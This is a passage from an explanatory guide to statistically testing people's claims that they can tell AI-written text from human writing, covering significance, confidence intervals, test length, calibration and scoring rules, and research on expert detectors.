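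A guesser gets 14 or more out of 20 right 5.8% of the time, so the essay reader's 70% just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. The same 70% on 40 items would be much stronger evidence, because a guesser gets 28 or more right only 0.8% of the time.

These figures show how often a guesser would do this well, not the probability that the judge was guessing. If 1,000 guessers took the 20-item test, about 21 would score 15 or more.

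When the tester has fixed the mix of AI and human texts in advance, a better method is to keep the judge's answers and shuffle the answer key thousands of times. The share of shuffles in which she scores at least as well as she did on the real key estimates how often luck alone would match her result, given how often she answers "AI". The essay reader flagged 12 essays in a set that was half AI. With a shuffled key, she would get 14 or more right 8.5% of the time. A person who calls everything AI gets the same score with every shuffle, so a lopsided set can't make their result look like skill.

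### How precise the score is

A score of 15 out of 20 is unlikely to be luck, but it leaves a lot of doubt about how good the judge is. The 95% interval runs from about 53% to 89%, so she could be barely better than chance or very good.

That interval comes from Wilson's formula, where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of items:

[*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] / (1 + 3.84/*n*)

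Many textbooks give a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 15 out of 20 it gives 56% to 94%. For 20 out of 20 it gives 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that a perfect score on a short test leaves no doubt. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the textbook formula is unreliable even in the middle of the range. When the true rate is 50%, its "95%" interval contains that rate 95.1% of the time with 17 items but only 91.9% of the time with 40. They recommend Wilson's formula, or a similar one named after Jeffreys, for 40 items or fewer. For longer tests, the tester can add two right answers and two wrong ones to the count and then use the textbook formula.

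Wilson's formula also works for the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately, but each is calculated from fewer items. The suspicious judge flagged 10 of 20 human essays, so her false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

For d', a rough interval is d' ± 1.96 × √*V*, where

*V* = *H*(1 − *H*)/(*a* × *h*²) + *F*(1 − *F*)/(*b* × *f*²).

*H* and *F* are the hit rate and the false alarm rate, *a* and *b* are the numbers of AI and human items, and *h* and *f* are the heights of the bell curve at z(*H*) and z(*F*). In Excel, NORM.S.DIST(z,FALSE) gives the height. For the essay reader, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.3, which includes 0, the score for no skill.

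Beating chance also doesn't prove that a judge is as accurate as she claimed. Suppose the history teacher who claimed 85% gets 34 out of 40. She is clearly not guessing, but the interval for her true accuracy runs from 71% to 93%. To show that her true accuracy is above 85%, she would need 38 right, because someone whose true accuracy is exactly 85% gets 38 or more just under 5% of the time.

### How many items to use

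A test can also be too short to reveal real skill. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, a judge whose true accuracy is 75% will fail 38% of the time.

A test's **power** is the chance that a judge with a given level of skill will pass it. A common choice is 80% power with a pass mark that a guesser has at most a 5% chance of reaching. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the number of items needed:

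*N* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the accuracy to beat, which is 0.5 for guessing, and *p*₁ is the judge's true accuracy. NIST also gives a correction that adds 1/(*p*₁ − *p*₀) because scores can only be whole numbers.

| True accuracy | Items needed | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 153 | 163 |
| 65% | 67 | 74 |
| 70% | 37 | 42 |
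| 75% | 23 | 27 |
| 80% | 15 | 19 |

The number of items needed rises steeply as the judge's accuracy gets closer to chance. For a judge who is right 75% of the time, 23 items are enough. The pass mark is 16, which she reaches 80% of the time and a guesser reaches 4.7% of the time. For a judge who is right 60% of the time, 153 items give a power of only about 76%, so the corrected figure of 163 is safer.

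The same formula works for testing a claim to be better than other people. In the video study, the average participant got 62.5% right. To show that someone with a true accuracy of 75% is better than that average, a tester would need about 87 clips, or 95 with the correction. These must be the same clips that the other people saw, or equally difficult ones.

A claim to a particular rank, such as the 80th percentile, needs an even longer test. The 18-clip video test had a reliability of only about 0.3 to 0.4, and testers often aim for 0.8. Reaching 0.8 would take roughly 120 to 170 clips, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability rises as a test gets longer.

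### Claims about false alarms

Someone who says "I never accuse a human wrongly" may well pass a short test, because rare errors seldom turn up in small samples. Surgeons face the same problem when an operation hasn't yet seriously harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the "rule of three". If something hasn't happened in *n* cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/*n*. They applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, and found that the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

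Someone who raises no false alarms on 30 human-written texts could still have a true false-alarm rate near 10%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 human-written texts without an error. If someone makes no errors on *n* such texts, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on their false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

One mistake doesn't rule out a low rate, but the test then has to be longer. The table shows how many human items it takes to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below a given level:

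| False alarms | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 items | 59 items | 299 items |
| 1 | 46 items | 93 items | 473 items |
| 2 | 61 items | 124 items | 628 items |

The history teacher also said that she would flag no more than one in ten student essays. A 40-essay test contains only about 20 human essays, so it can't confirm this. Even if she flagged none of them, her true rate could be as high as 14%. Flagging five or more of the 20 would count against her claim, because that would happen only about 4% of the time if her true rate were 10%.

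Supporting a rate below 1% takes a lot of work. At two minutes an essay, reading 300 human essays takes ten hours, and she must also read AI essays mixed in at random. The result would apply only to similar writing, so a perfect record on 300 newspaper articles wouldn't show that she would rarely misjudge essays by teenagers.

### Scores below chance

Someone who guesses is as likely to get 5 or fewer out of 20 right as 15 or more, so an occasional terrible score means little. In the video study, the lowest d' was −1.52, which corresponds to 5 right out of 18. If every participant had the same 62.5% chance of judging each clip correctly, about three of the 973 would still have scored 5 or lower.

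A score that stays well below chance on a long test means the judge has some ability to tell the items apart but is labeling them backwards. Somebody who was only guessing would get about half right, not be wrong 75% of the time. The judge might, for example, take spelling mistakes as a sign of AI when only the human writers made any.

Before concluding that a judge who scores below chance is reading a cue backwards, the tester should rule out simpler explanations. The key may be reversed, the judge may have mixed up the two buttons, or the scoring may count "unsure" as wrong. The tester may also have picked AI items that look human and human items that look artificial. A new test with a checked key and randomly chosen items would remove all of these causes, but a judge who reads a cue backwards would probably still score below chance.

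Her claim fails either way, since anyone who trusted her answers would do worse than by tossing a coin. Reversing her old answers would turn 5 out of 20 into 15 out of 20, but she would be doing it after seeing the key, so she needs to prove the reversed rule on new items.

### Three ways to ruin the result

**Stopping when ahead.** Suppose a guesser checks her score after every item from the tenth to the twentieth, and stops as soon as her score so far would pass a 5% significance test. She passes 7.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% if she has to judge all 20. Her chance of passing rises the longer she can continue. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated researchers comparing two groups that didn't really differ. Those who started with 10 people in each group, and checked again after every addition up to 50, found a "significant" difference 22% of the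 time instead of 5%. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) points out that with unlimited data, a significant result is guaranteed eventually.

The tester should fix the number of items before the test and score it only at the end. The tester should also report every attempt, not just the best one, because a guesser who takes five separate 20-item tests has a 10% chance of scoring 15 or more on at least one of them.

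**Discarding items afterwards.** A score of 12 out of 20 is unremarkable, because a guesser does at least that well 25% of the time. But suppose the judge persuades the tester that four of the items she got wrong were unfair. Her score becomes 12 out of 16, and a guesser does at least that well only 3.8% of the time. Each objection may sound reasonable, but nobody has looked for unfair items among the ones she got right. Stefan and Schönbrodt found that researchers who try many ways of excluding unusual data can raise their false positive rate from 5% to almost 30%.

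Before she sees the key, the judge should mark any item she recognises or objects to. The tester can then report the score both with and without those items, as Simmons and colleagues ask researchers to do when they exclude data.

Counting many judgements of one item as independent is a mistake. If 50 people judge one AI essay and 40 call it AI, the tester has learned about only one essay, which may be an obvious one. To draw conclusions about AI essays in general, the tester needs more essays, and adding more people won't help much.

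A rough formula shows how much this matters. If *m* people judge each item, and differences between items account for a share *r* of the variation in right and wrong answers, the total number of judgements is worth about

total / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

independent ones. In Högemann and colleagues' study of landscapes and interiors, 104 people judged five images from the generator FLUX.1-dev, making 520 judgements. Differences between images accounted for about 24% of the variation across the whole study. If the same share applies to these five, the 520 judgements are worth only about 20 independent ones. This is probably too pessimistic, because some of that 24% reflects differences between generators.

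A test of one judge can have the same problem if the tester cuts ten passages from one essay or uses several versions of one photograph. Kim and colleagues used three portraits of each person, so they also calculated intervals that treated each person's portraits as a group. For one of the leading models, GPT-5.5, this made almost no difference. But a tester can't count on that, so it is safest to use each source only once.

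### Which statistic fits which claim

The minimums below assume that each item comes from a different source and that the tester fixed the number of items in advance. The minimums in the first, second and fourth rows are meant to give about 80% power.

| Claim | Statistic | Sensible minimum |
|---|---|---|
| "I can tell", with a true accuracy of about 75% | Number right, compared with guessing | 27 items |
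| "I'm slightly better than a coin", with a true accuracy of about 60% | Number right, compared with guessing | 163 items |
| "I'm right 85% of the time" | Accuracy with its 95% interval | 100 items, for a margin of about 7 points either way |
| "I'm better than most people", with a true accuracy of 75% against their 62.5% | Accuracy, compared with other people's on the same items | 95 items |
| "I'm at the 80th percentile" | Rank among people who judged the same items | 120 to 170 items |
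| "I can tell them apart, whichever way I lean" | d', reported with c | 50 AI and 50 human items, for a margin of about 0.5 either way when d' is near 1 |
| "I wrongly accuse fewer than one human in ten" | False alarm rate, reported with the hit rate | 29 human items without an error |
| "I wrongly accuse fewer than one human in a hundred" | False alarm rate, reported with the hit rate | 299 human items without an error |
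| "When I'm sure, I'm right more than 95% of the time" | Share right among the answers she was sure about | 59 such answers without an error |

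## How to score the confidence

A tester can measure a judge's accuracy with the answer key alone. To test whether the judge knows how accurate she is, the tester also needs to collect her estimates and probabilities before she sees the key.

### What to ask

Before the first item, the judge writes down how many answers she expects to get right and where she thinks she would rank among 100 people of an agreed kind, such as teachers in schools like hers. After the last item she answers both questions again, as Xue and colleagues had their participants do. The first estimates show what she believed beforehand, and the second also reflect what she learned from how hard the items felt.

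She also gives a probability with every answer. An estimate of her total score can't replace these probabilities, because the two may not match. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle describes experiments in which people guessed their total scores fairly well but gave poor confidence ratings on individual questions.

Either of two scales works for the probability. On the first, she answers "AI" or "human" and says how likely that answer is to be right, from 50% to 100%. On the second, she says only how likely the item is to be AI, from 0% to 100%. "Human, 80% sure" on the first scale is the same as 20% on the second.

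The 50–100% scale suits most tests of AI detection because it matches the way people make the claim and always yields an answer to mark. On the 0–100% scale, a reply of 50% gives the tester no answer to mark right or wrong. The advantage of the 0–100% scale, Merkle points out, is that the tester controls how often the statement "this is AI" is true, whereas the share of right answers depends partly on the judge's skill. But if a judge who has no idea writes 60% for one item and 40% for the next, both replies make her look more certain than she is. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, warn that testers using this scale can't tell such random slips from real overconfidence.

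A confidence rating from 1 to 7 can't be checked for calibration, because a "5" doesn't stand for a specific probability of being right. A tester might spread the seven points evenly from 50% to 100%, so that a "4" becomes 75%, but the judge never stated that probability. Her ratings can still show whether she is right more often when she feels surer.

### The calibration table

Suppose a judge classifies 100 texts on the 50–100% scale, using only three levels of confidence:

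| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 20 points |
| 95% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 30 points |
| All | 100 | 59 | 59% | 16 points |

Her average confidence is 75%, because the 95% answers are only a fifth of the total. She was right 59% of the time, so her overprecision is 16 points. If she had also predicted 70 right answers before the test and 64 after it, she would have overestimated her score by 11 points and then by 5, so one person can have three different overconfidence figures for the same test.

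To draw a **calibration curve**, the tester plots confidence along the bottom of a graph and the percentage of correct answers up the side. A perfectly calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, because answers given with 60% confidence, for example, are correct 60% of the time. This judge's points all lie below the diagonal, and they get further from it as her confidence rises. Between her least and most confident answers, her confidence rises by 35 percentage points but her accuracy by only 10.

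### The Brier score

The Brier score combines confidence and accuracy in one number. For each answer, the tester squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, a right answer gets a penalty of 0.2², or 0.04, and a wrong one gets 0.8², or 0.64.

| Confidence | Cost of right answers | Cost of wrong answers | Total |
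|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22 × 0.16 | 18 × 0.36 | 10.00 |
| 80% | 24 × 0.04 | 16 × 0.64 | 11.20 |
| 95% | 13 × 0.0025 | 7 × 0.9025 | 6.35 |

The total is 27.55, so her average over 100 answers is 0.2755, where zero would be perfect. Although she was right 59 times, she scored worse than someone who said "50%" every time without looking at the texts. That person would have scored 0.25, because a 50% answer scores 0.25 whether it is right or wrong.

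*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on prediction tournaments, recommends comparing forecasters with a simple baseline like this one. The usual **skill score** is 1 minus the judge's Brier score divided by the baseline's. Hers is 1 − 0.2755/0.25, or about −10%.

A bad Brier score can have different causes, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. Take all the answers at one level of confidence, *p*, and let *q* be the share of them that are right. Their average cost is

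*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

At the 80% level this gives 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28, which matches 11.20 divided by 40. The first piece is the penalty for stating the wrong number. The second would remain even if she had stated the right one. Averaged over all the answers, the second piece splits again, because it gets smaller when the levels differ in how often they are right. If *Q* is the overall share right, the result is

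Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

| Part | What it averages | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | (*p* − *q*)² | 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.30² | 0.0350 |
| Resolution | (*q* − *Q*)² | 0.4 × 0.04² + 0.4 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.06² | 0.0014 |
| Uncertainty | *Q*(1 − *Q*) | 0.59 × 0.41 | 0.2419 |

The uncertainty term is the score she would have had by saying "59%" every time. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives a test for whether any set of forecasts improves on that score: their resolution must be larger than their calibration error. Her calibration error is 25 times her resolution, so her confidence ratings scored worse than a constant 59%.

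Better calibration alone would help her a little. If she had said 55%, 60% and 65% instead of 60%, 80% and 95%, she would have scored 0.2405, slightly better than the person who always says 50%. To do much better, she would have to get more answers right or learn which of her answers to trust.

The name "uncertainty" is misleading on the 50–100% scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling the term "knowledge", because it depends on how often the judge picks the right answer. On the 0–100% scale it depends on the base rate, which the tester sets. Both scales give the same Brier score but divide it differently. If this judge answered "AI" half the time and was about equally accurate with either answer, the 0–100% scale would give an uncertainty of about 0.25, a calibration error of 0.035 and a resolution of 0.01. Resolution on this scale measures how well her probabilities separate AI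 texts from human ones, so it isn't comparable with resolution on the 50–100% scale.

### Why honesty pays

The squaring in the Brier score is there for a reason. Suppose the judge privately thinks that an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and wonders what to write down:

| She writes | Expected cost, squared gap | Expected cost, plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
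| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With squared gaps, a judge who is 70% sure does best by writing 70%, because any other number adds the square of its distance from 70% to her expected penalty. With plain gaps, she does best by claiming certainty, which encourages exaggeration. A **proper scoring rule** gives a judge her best expected score when she states what she believes. The tester should explain this before the test, in words such as "you can't improve your score by sounding surer than you are".

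The guarantee covers the average score. If 50 judges compete and only the best wins a prize, a judge may do better by gambling on extreme answers.

The **logarithmic score** is also proper. It charges each answer the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what turned out to be true. A wrong answer at 80% leaves 20% for the truth and costs −ln(0.2), or 1.61. The two rules differ most in how they treat near-certainty:

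| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 1.00 | Infinite |

This judge's average logarithmic score is 0.805, compared with 0.693 for answering "50%" every time. She is 16% worse than that baseline by the logarithmic score and 10% worse by the Brier score. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) shows that the logarithmic score has the same three parts as the Brier score. Her uncertainty is 0.677, her calibration error is 0.131 and her resolution is 0.003. The 20 answers at 95% account for two thirds of this calibration error, but only half of the one in her Brier score.

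The logarithmic score suits settings where false certainty does the most harm, such as formal accusations. But a single wrong answer given at 100% confidence carries an infinite penalty, which a judge can't offset however well she does otherwise. The Brier score is therefore the better choice for most tests. A tester who prefers the logarithmic score should cap confidence at 99% and tell the judge beforehand.

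### Perfectly calibrated and useless

Suppose a man tosses a coin to label each of the 100 texts "AI" or "human" and gives his confidence as 50% every time. He gets 50 right. His calibration is perfect and his Brier score of 0.25 is better than the judge's 0.2755, but his answers contain no information about who wrote the texts. The judge's answers contain a little, so anyone who ignored her confidence ratings and treated every answer as 59% likely to be right would do slightly better than chance.

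The opposite case is a badly calibrated judge whose confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. This shouldn't happen with honest judges in a two-answer test, because someone who could pick out her own mistakes would change those answers before handing them in. Resolution therefore has a limit that depends on accuracy. For a judge with 59% accuracy, the maximum is 0.037, reached by knowing 18 of 100 answers for certain and guessing the other 82. The judge in the example reached about 4% of that maximum.

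### Does confidence track correctness?

Resolution depends on how the tester groups the answers. The **area under the type 2 curve** avoids this problem because it needs no grouping. The tester calculates it like the area under the ROC curve, but pairs right answers with wrong ones instead of AI items with human ones, and compares the confidence given for each answer. A result of 50% means that confidence does not help predict whether an answer is right.

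The judge has 59 right answers and 41 wrong ones. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 2,419 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 874 of them, and 871 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so her area under the ROC curve is (874 + 435.5)/2,419, or 54%.

To plot the curve, the tester chooses a cut-off for "high confidence" and calculates the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that meet it. With a cut-off of 80%, 63% of right answers and 56% of wrong ones qualify. With a cut-off of 95%, the shares are 22% and 17%. Both points lie only slightly above the diagonal, where the two shares would be equal.

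The measure works with ratings from 1 to 7 because only their order matters. It is also unaffected by how high a person's ratings are in general, so a judge who added 5 points to every rating would keep the same area. *Measuring metacognitive performance* emphasises this advantage over simple correlations.

However, the area rises with accuracy, even if the judge's self-knowledge stays the same. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from laboratory experiments and found that this one increased strongly as the task got easier. The standard model of two overlapping bell curves shows how large the effect can be. These are the areas for an unbiased judge whose confidence uses all the evidence behind her answers:

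| Accuracy | d' | Best possible area |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.46 | 57% |
| 69% | 1 | 66% |
| 84% | 2 | 80% |

So the judge's area of 54% is poor, but nobody with her accuracy could be expected to get much above 57%. A more accurate judge with an area of 66% might have no better insight into her own answers.

**Meta-d'** corrects for this. It is the d' a judge would need for her confidence ratings to separate her right answers from her wrong ones as well as they do, if she used all her evidence to make them. The tester divides it by her actual d'. If her d' is 1 and her meta-d' is 0.7, the ratio is 0.7, and Fleming and Lau would say that she lost 30% of the evidence behind her answers when she rated her confidence. Calculating meta-d' requires specialised software, which is free.

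The correction can reverse a comparison. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) asked language models to classify sentences and rate their confidence. Mistral-Medium-2508 had a smaller type 2 area but a higher ratio when telling spoken from written sentences than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had when telling positive from negative ones. Mistral's smaller area is consistent with its lower d', which the ratio corrects for.

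Meta-d' has problems that matter for AI detection:

- When d' is close to zero, as it often is for people judging AI output, the ratio divides by almost nothing and can take absurd values.
- It relies on the bell-curve model, and recent work has found that the ratio isn't fully independent of accuracy or of a person's general level of confidence.
- It assumes that the items are about equally hard. If a test mixes crude fakes with excellent ones, a judge can seem to know herself well merely by noticing which fakes are crude.

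Both measures also need long tests. Rahnev compared estimates from people's odd-numbered and even-numbered judgements. The average correlation between the two was 0.42 with 50 judgements and 0.86 with 100. People's results also changed from day to day, and even with 400 judgements, the meta-d' ratio had a reliability of only 0.42 across days. A single session is therefore weak evidence that someone has unusually good or bad self-knowledge in general.

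### Hard tests make people look overconfident

The judge could reasonably object that the texts were hard and that almost everyone looks overconfident on a hard test. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people answering two-choice general-knowledge questions were overconfident on sets where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the **hard-easy effect**.

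Juslin and colleagues argue that much of it comes from how researchers measure confidence. One cause is that the scale runs only from 50% to 100%. A person who is guessing should say 50%, so any error in using the scale can only make her look too sure, while a person who is certain can only err downwards. From almost 40,000 answers collected in their own laboratory, they estimated that such errors alone would produce 6 points of overconfidence where people get half the questions right, and 6 points of underconfidence where they get them all right.

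Another cause, familiar from the Dunning-Kruger dispute, is using the same score to measure both how hard the test is and how overconfident the judge is. Bad luck lowers the score, which makes the test look harder and the judge look more overconfident.

Merkle shows mathematically that the presence of the effect can't distinguish a good judge from a bad one. Across a series of short tests, a judge who gives exactly the right probability for every item will still seem overconfident on the tests where she was unlucky and underconfident on the others. Judges whose ratings have nothing to do with the questions show the effect too.

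The choice of questions matters as well. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 results from questions that researchers had picked with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined set, such as all the countries in the world:

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by researchers | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| Drawn at random | 73% | 72% | 1 point |

People were equally confident on picked and random questions, but more of the picked questions were misleading. Difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference in overconfidence. When the team compared only hard sets with the same accuracy, 65%, overconfidence was still 10 points for picked questions and 5 for random ones. The team then corrected the random sets from its own laboratory for the ends of the scale and the double use of the score. This left 3 points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy and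 6 points of underconfidence at 100%, a trend too weak to distinguish from chance. The team advises caution about the exact figures because each correction rests on assumptions.

The tester can roughly compare the judge's overconfidence with the trends that Juslin and colleagues found. At 59% accuracy, those trends, before any correction, predict about 7 points of overconfidence on randomly selected questions and 13 or 14 on hand-picked ones. The judge's 16 points are higher than both, but only slightly higher than the second figure, which is the closer comparison if the tester picked the most convincing AI texts. The research used general-knowledge questions, which may be a poor guide to AI detection.

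The difficulty of the texts excuses her less than it seems to. She could have said 55% when a text gave her little to go on, and a student accused because she said "95%" is harmed whatever caused the error. Her record on these texts is a good reason to discount her confidence on similar ones, but not to call her overconfident in general, because the same habits might make her look underconfident on easier texts.

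To find out, the tester can draw a second set at random, rather than by difficulty, from the kind of material the person being tested normally reads. Anyone comparing her overconfidence on hard and easy items should split the answers in two, as before, using one half to classify the items and the other to measure overconfidence. Otherwise, a lucky guess could make an item look easier and also make her look less overconfident on it.

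### How many judgements a curve needs

Each point on a calibration curve rests on only some of the answers. Wilson's formula gives these 95% intervals for the judge's true accuracy at each level:

| Confidence | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22 of 40 | 40% to 69% |
| 80% | 24 of 40 | 45% to 74% |
| 95% | 13 of 20 | 43% to 82% |

The first interval includes 60%, so she may be well calibrated when she is least sure. The other two exclude 80% and 95%, so her overconfidence at those levels is unlikely to be bad luck. But the three intervals overlap almost completely, so the rise from 55% to 65% right could easily be chance, and it is the only sign that she is more accurate when she is more confident.

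Small groups also distort the parts of the Brier score, because chance moves the share of correct answers in each group away from its true value. With groups of these sizes, a perfectly calibrated judge would average a calibration error of about 0.0045, and a judge whose confidence was unrelated to her accuracy would average a resolution of about 0.0048. The judge's calibration error of 0.035 is far above 0.0045. Her resolution of 0.0014 is below 0.0048, so the test gives no evidence that she knows which of her answers to trust.

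The overall gap between confidence and accuracy is more dependable, because it uses every answer. Its 95% interval is roughly

gap ± 1.96 × √((Brier score − gap²)/*n*).

For the judge, this is 0.16 ± 0.10, or 6 to 26 percentage points. With similar answers, the margin of error would be about ±15 points after 40 judgements, ±7 after 200 and ±5 after 400. The 40-text afternoon test can therefore detect only severe overprecision.

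If the judge may write any percentage, such as 62% or 87%, the tester has to group neighbouring answers before plotting them. More groups show more detail, but each contains fewer answers and is noisier (*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, 2025). Grouping also changes the score slightly. The three parts then add up exactly only if the tester first replaces each answer with its group's average (*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, 2026). Offering the judge a few fixed levels is simpler. If the answers already exist, the tester should choose the groups without looking at which answers were right.

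Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that calibration is a property of individuals, so pooling many people's answers to get more data can mislead. An overconfident judge and an underconfident one can average out to a perfect curve that describes neither. Pooling is riskier still when many people judge the same few items, because two or three deceptive items can make the whole group look overconfident.

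A sensible minimum is 100 judgements per judge. That is enough to estimate the gap between a judge's average confidence and her accuracy to within about 10 points, to draw a rough calibration curve with three confidence levels, and to get an early indication of whether she is more confident when she is right. Estimating her accuracy at each level to within 10 points takes 60 to 100 answers per level, or about 200 to 300 in all if she uses the three levels equally. Most people use them unequally, so "almost certain", the level that matters most, may take the longest to reach that number.

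## Judging a claim to be an expert detector

Before running a full test, a tester can more easily check whether a self-described expert has had any way to learn the skill. If the expert already has an impressive score, it also matters how she came to take the test, how long ago she took it, and whether she could do as well again.

### Where experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements are often right. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that people acquire it only under two conditions. There must be valid cues, meaning observable signs that go reliably with the right answer, and the person must have a good chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick,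 clear feedback.

Nurses who care for sick newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified several signs, some of them new to the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Some will still do well by luck, and Kahneman and Klein warn that they are prone to believe in a skill they don't have.

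Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Someone who hunts for AI pictures online could be similarly misled if her accusations prompt other people to look for faults and find some.

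*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that researchers paid too little attention to the kind of task an expert faces. In that review, experienced livestock judges, grain inspectors, chess masters and test pilots did well, while experienced stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and poor at others.

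Several of the features that Shanteau used to separate the two groups apply to AI detection:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when | Spotting AI output |
|---|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It keeps changing | A finished essay stays the same, but the models that write essays change |
| They judge objects | They judge behaviour | An essay is an object, but the question is how somebody produced it |
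| The task repeats | Every case is unique | Teachers and editors read many similar texts |
| They get feedback | They get none | Readers seldom learn who wrote a text |
| They can split the problem into parts | They can't | A reader can consider vocabulary, structure and quotations separately |

Most readers get no feedback on their guesses about whether a text is AI-written. People who write or edit with a chatbot every day don't get it either, but they are better placed because they know which text came from the chatbot. They see hundreds of labelled examples, which is roughly how a child learns to tell dogs from cats. Editors who also work on human writing see plenty of both kinds. If there are real experts at spotting AI text, this is a sensible group to search.

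### Five people who could do it

The strongest evidence that such experts exist comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They took 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle and approximate length. Five freelancers read all 60 articles in random order, without the titles. For each article, they answered "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their answer in a paragraph, without being told which answers were right.

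Four of the five were close to guessing. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, who read the same articles:

| | Four non-experts | Five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| False alarm rate | 51.7% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | About 52% | About 94% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.39 |

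(The article's text gives slightly different false alarm rates of 52.5% and 3.3%. The experts' individual results also average 3.3%.)

The experts made about an eighth as many mistakes as the non-experts, but their average confidence was only about a third of a point higher. A listener could hardly have used confidence to tell the people with near-perfect skill from those who were guessing.

The non-experts gave reasons too, so being able to give reasons did not guarantee skill. They tended to treat unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and correct grammar as a sign of a human writer. One of them was an author and English tutor who had never used AI. Another used AI every day, but not for writing. Neither professional writing nor heavy use of AI seems to be enough by itself to make someone an expert detector, though these are single cases.

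The way the researchers found the other four experts makes the result more convincing. Every group has a top scorer, so testing many people and quoting the best scores will always produce "experts", even if everyone is guessing. Russell and colleagues instead predicted from their first top scorer that other people who often write or edit with AI would also be good at spotting it. If the first person had merely been lucky, we wouldn't expect people with the same background to do better than anyone else.

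The researchers chose the recruits by test as well as by background. Ten people who fitted the profile first judged five difficult articles, each of which at most two of the original five readers had judged correctly. The five who got at least four right went on to the rest of the 60 articles, and four of them reached the required score of 54.

The 92.7% is therefore partly due to selection, because the researchers would have left out anyone who did much worse. Luck can't explain the scores, since someone guessing would get 54 or more out of 60 about once in 20 billion attempts. But fitting the profile didn't guarantee skill, as only four of the ten qualified. That result is compatible with a true share anywhere from 17% to 69%, and the trial may have screened out some people who would have done well on the full set.

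A fairer measure comes from four later rounds, each with 60 new articles. In two of them, the researchers also tried to disguise the AI text. Each cell gives the hit rate, then the false alarm rate, in per cent:

| | GPT-4o (first round) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, disguised | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 7 | 90 / 23 |
| Expert 2 | 97 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 87 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 87 / 10 |
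| Expert 3 | 87 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| Expert 4 | 90 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
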